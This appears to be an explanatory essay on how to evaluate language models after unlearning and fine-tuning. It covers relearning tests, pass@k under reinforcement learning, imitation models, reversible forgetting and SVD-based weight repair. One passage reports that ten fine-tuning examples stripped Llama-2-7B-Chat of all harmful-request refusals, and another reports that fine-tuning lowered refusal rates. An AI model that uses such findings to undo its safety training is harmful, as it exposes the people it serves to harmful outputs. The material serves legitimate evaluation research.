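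| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not reached |

SSD and POUR-D relearned the removed class faster than the retrained references and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes, so they had probably kept useful information about the removed class. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but its 0% accuracy on the other classes suggests it was labeling nearly every picture as the removed class. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence of retained information unless the model still works on the other classes.

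A model can differ internally from a retrained reference because it still has the knowledge or because unlearning damaged something else, so a difference alone doesn't prove that knowledge remains. Amnesiac's similarity to the retrained references was only 0.09, far lower than SSD's, yet it never relearned the class in this test.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a cleaner experiment with small language models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two models gave almost the same probabilities on both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

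A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the copying itself didn't cause the fast relearning. The two copying models differed mainly in what their weights contained at the start. The researchers got the same result when the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division. So even a model whose outputs match a retrained reference almost perfectly may still have much of the ability that was supposed to be removed. These were small models trained for the experiment, but an output-based test of a larger model is unlikely to be stricter.

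### When fast relearning is misleading

Fast relearning doesn't always mean that the removed knowledge was still there. Related knowledge can also speed up learning, as when someone who speaks Spanish quickly learns Portuguese. Comparing the model with a retrained reference largely solves this problem, because the reference has the related knowledge too. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that without such a reference, nobody can say how many training steps would count as fast.

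The form of the training text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure to the forgotten material restored answers more effectively than text on the same topic. *BLUR* (2025) reports that forgotten answers partly returned even after training on text of little relevance, and improved slightly after training on the filler text "Lorem ipsum". Filler can't teach the model facts, so this training may have restored access to facts it still had. Or it may only have made the answers more fluent, which would also raise their word overlap with the original answers.

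Even so, slow relearning is a hard standard to meet. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly relearned the forgotten TOFU answers. A new method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining without those answers.

Deeb and Roger avoid much of the problem by never retraining the model on the facts they test. They divide the facts it was meant to forget into groups that don't help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They retrain the unlearned model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Learning when one event happened shouldn't teach the model when another did, so if accuracy on the fifth group also recovers, the model probably still contained those facts.

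With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from its original training, for every method tested. The measure is

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after the same retraining}} .$$

The ratio makes recovery look somewhat more complete than it is, because guessing counts towards both accuracies. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a recovery of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 36.6 of the 45 points above that baseline, or 81%. It has still recovered most of the knowledge, without any training on the tested facts.

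An evaluator can add a control that needs no retrained reference. Before unlearning, they write invented facts in the same form as the real ones and check that the original model doesn't know them. After unlearning, they train separate copies of the model on the real facts and on the invented ones, in equal amounts. If the model learns the real facts much faster, general skill with that kind of question can't fully explain the difference. The real facts may also be easier to guess from other things the model knows, so the invented ones should be just as plausible.

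## Checking a model after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to judge than compression because it is meant to change the model, so it produces gains and losses together. Developers usually look first at the task they trained the model for, where the gains are.

Abro and Tahir (2026) give an extreme example in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, and its score on such questions rose from 63.1% to 75.3%, but its score on GSM8K's grade-school word problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%.

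In all, they trained two small models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three points and 30 fell by at least three. All but one of the 14 models got worse on at least one benchmark, but the average over all nine often hid this. When Qwen was trained on a question-answering task, its average rose from 64.0% to 71.3%, while its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 47.7% to 35.9%.

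### Better first answers, fewer solvable problems

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The headline result is usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

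$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k for each of its problems. Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has two problems. The base model (before fine-tuning) solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model solves them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 47% | 57% | 99.9% |
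| Tuned model | 45% | 49.5% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt, the tuned model is 15 points better. From the third attempt on, the base model is ahead, because the tuned model can no longer solve the second problem at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training helps a model find solutions it could already produce and doesn't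 teach it new ones.

The trained models' answers are also less varied, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the result. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$.

### Are the extra solutions lucky guesses?

With enough attempts, random guessing can produce the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

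*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if another language model judges that its reasoning is right too. The base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which had inflated its pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts. In the two-problem example, the base model solves both problems at a threshold of 5%, one at 20% and none at 80%. The tuned model solves one at every threshold.

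Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had one for five of six, but six problems are too few to draw much from. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which is better evidence because code that must pass a set of tests is almost impossible to guess.

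### Whether training can add solvable problems

The evidence is weaker for the claim that this training never teaches anything new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of that length. But when they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what the models could reliably do, it raised pass@128 on longer problems. They counted a solution only if every step was right, so lucky guesses at the final answer didn't count.

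In ordinary models, gains and losses happen at the same time. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

They blame training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts is right, $p$ is roughly 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but still makes the model favour a few solutions. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above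 the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

Longer training might also help. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues from a simplified mathematical model that coverage, the range of problems a model can solve, shrinks at first and may grow later. The best-known long training run, ProRL, was designed to keep the model exploring. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting model with its starting model question by question. On a few kinds of puzzle, including one about colouring graphs, the ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. But over 3,404 questions, its second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed 175 that the starting model solved.

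Some of those changes are noise. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 37% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts in a given run. But noise doesn't explain the net loss, because McNemar's statistic for 48 gains and 175 losses is about 72, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training. Before each round, they showed the model a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability. Average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The worked solutions may account for much of that gain, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

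The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which training mostly makes success more reliable on tasks the base model already manages, but may produce new abilities near the edge of what it can do. These experiments fit that view, but they all used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so we can't infer from them how much the far larger training runs behind the leading models add.

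### Solutions the model no longer starts

A model that stops producing a solution may be unable to carry it out, or it may just never begin it. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, to distinguish these cases. A computer can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle.

Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a three-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Zhou and Li gave the step-275 model the opening of a solution, such as "4 ×". This raised its completion rate for solutions of that kind from 1.8% to 21.2%. With the same opening, the step-50 model completed only 11.3%, so further training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it rarely started. In a second model,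 trained with another algorithm, the opening helped less, raising completion from 10.4% to 18.8%.

Blending some of the later layers with their step-50 weights raised coverage by 37% without lowering pass@1, so much of the lost coverage was still within the model's ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that this training changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

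When a model's coverage narrows, gains elsewhere hide the lost problems in the average, as with flips that cancel. They don't make up for those problems, so this isn't compensation in the strict sense. Pass@k at several values of $k$ will reveal the loss if both models get the same number of attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also advises reporting which problems the base model solved and the trained model didn't.

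How much this matters depends on how the model will be used. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of worked solutions. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning version scored 40.8% with one attempt per problem, against 36.0% for the imitation version. With 256 attempts, the imitation version scored higher, 66.9% against 55.2%. The reinforcement learning version is therefore the better choice for showing users a single answer, while the imitation version is better for generating hundreds of candidates if the right one can be identified.

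### Style that passes for ability

In 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on answers written by ChatGPT, and the results seemed close to the original. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models had picked up ChatGPT's style and its way of following instructions, but had improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble seeing the gap between these models and ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed it clearly.

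Later work has overturned the broader 2023 conclusion that imitation transfers only style, though the warning about the raters still holds. Yue and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained on long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Its pass@k was well above its base model's at every number of attempts, probably because worked solutions show how to reach an answer, while a polished reply mostly shows what an answer looks like.

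Automatic tests can produce a similar error. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, the original Qwen model scored 50.6% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description. It scored 87.8% after training on medical questions, 88.1% after training on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 87.3% after training on pronoun puzzles. Each kind of training probably taught the model to answer in the form the grader accepts, since three such different subjects are unlikely to have improved its common sense by nearly the same amount.

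Chen and colleagues found a related effect in reinforcement learning. When they counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers was right, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning after training therefore comes from presenting answers better.

An imitation model of the 2023 kind isn't compensating, because it need not have lost anything. It passed the raters' test without ever having the ability they credited it with. Raters who can't tell that an ability is missing probably won't notice a damaged one either. Questions with checkable answers expose both problems if the grading ignores style, accepts any reasonable format, and covers the base model as well as the tuned one.

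### Forgetting that reverses

A fine-tuned model can also fail a test on something it still knows. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) begins with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After ten training passes over ten examples that gave it a new identity, it resisted none. The researchers thought it implausible that ten examples could erase what about 100,000 safety examples had taught, so they tried to restore the refusals by training the model on ten harmful requests paired with the original model's refusals. They found that, in general, brief training on a few old examples can undo this kind of forgetting, which they called spurious.

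Refusal is a weak test case, though, because it is easy to learn. A model without any safety training might also start refusing after ten examples. As with relearning speed after unlearning, the result has to be compared with that of a model that never had the ability.

Facts are a better test, because nobody can guess them from a few unrelated examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a transformer the biographies of invented people until it recalled all the facts, then trained it only on new people. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. The old facts never appeared again in training, so the ones it recovered must have remained in the weights.

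Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts together. In an invented example, a model has to name someone's hometown. The right answer, Boston, has a logit of 8, the best of the other old cities has 6, and the cities in the new biographies have 5. Training on the new people adds 4 to the logit of every new city, raising each to 9, so the model now gives a wrong answer. But Boston still has a higher logit than every other old city, so the model hasn't lost the fact.

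To test this, they measured the average change in the logits across old facts of the same type and subtracted it from each fact's logits. The collapse disappeared, but the slow decline remained. The decline came from changes specific to each fact, and that part of the forgetting was real.

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model trained on ordinary text. When the new facts were about invented people, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, as before. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, its recall of old facts never recovered, even after it had learned every new fact.

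The model still stored most of these facts too. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits any change to a weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest pattern from the change in each matrix, and the model recalled most of the old facts again. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

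### Repairing a model by filtering the weight change

Abro and Tahir use the same decomposition to repair a fine-tuned model without any training data. Their method treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, which gives the change $\Delta$.
2. Split $\Delta$ into patterns $u_i v_i^\top$ with strengths $s_i$.
3. Discard every pattern weaker than a threshold $\tau$. For a square matrix, $\tau$ is about 2.86 times the median strength.
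4. Add the remaining patterns to the original weights:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{original}} + \sum_{s_i>\tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Random noise in a matrix produces many patterns of limited strength, and random-matrix theory gives the limit used as the threshold. Patterns above the threshold probably carry what the model learned. In one matrix of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 patterns exceeded it. The whole repair took at most three minutes on one graphics processor.

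The table shows the medical model again. The last column is for a much simpler repair, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

| | Original | Fine-tuned | Filtered | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| MATH-500 | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| TriviaQA | 47.7% | 36.7% | 50.3% | 49.7% |

Both repairs kept the medical gain and undid most of the damage, so this case is no reason to prefer the filter. Over all 14 fine-tuned models, the filter reversed 80.9% of the damage and kept 73.1% of the incidental gains, while averaging reversed 76.3% and kept 55.8%. Most of the filter's advantage came from the Qwen models. On Llama, averaging did better on four of the seven tasks and the filter on one.

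The filter also restored some safety training. Fine-tuning Llama on pronoun puzzles lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the filter raised it to 84.0%.

### What recovery proves

The medical model's 1.1% on GSM8K was certainly misleading, since the same model solved 26.4% of the much harder competition problems in MATH-500. It may have been able to do arithmetic all along. Perhaps it had stopped writing out its working, or gave its answers in a form that the grader couldn't parse. Reading a few dozen of its answers would probably settle this.

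But the repair itself is poor evidence, because it starts from the original weights. Discarding the whole change would restore all the lost abilities, but it would prove only that the original model had them. A filter that discards 3,042 of 3,072 patterns comes close to that. The result does show that most of the damage came from parts of the change that the medical skill didn't need, so the developer could have gained the skill without most of that damage.

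Palit and colleagues' repair is better evidence of what the fine-tuned model retained, since a single pattern per matrix can hardly hold a large collection of separate facts. The recovery during continued training is even stronger evidence, because no part of the original weights was put back.

The two repairs are also nearly opposite, since one removes only the strongest pattern and the other removes all except the strongest patterns. Each worked on the models its inventors tried, so the location of the damage must depend on the training. An evaluator therefore can't assume that either repair will work on a new model.

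Reversible forgetting is close to the opposite of compensation, because the model performs worse than its stored knowledge would allow. Comparing the model with the original on each benchmark reveals the drop. To check whether the ability remains, the evaluator can try a different prompt, then a list of possible answers, then brief training on a few old examples, with a control model that never had the ability. The ability may still be there even if none of these restores it. In the experiment with real products, further training never brought the old facts back, but most returned when the researchers removed one pattern from each matrix.
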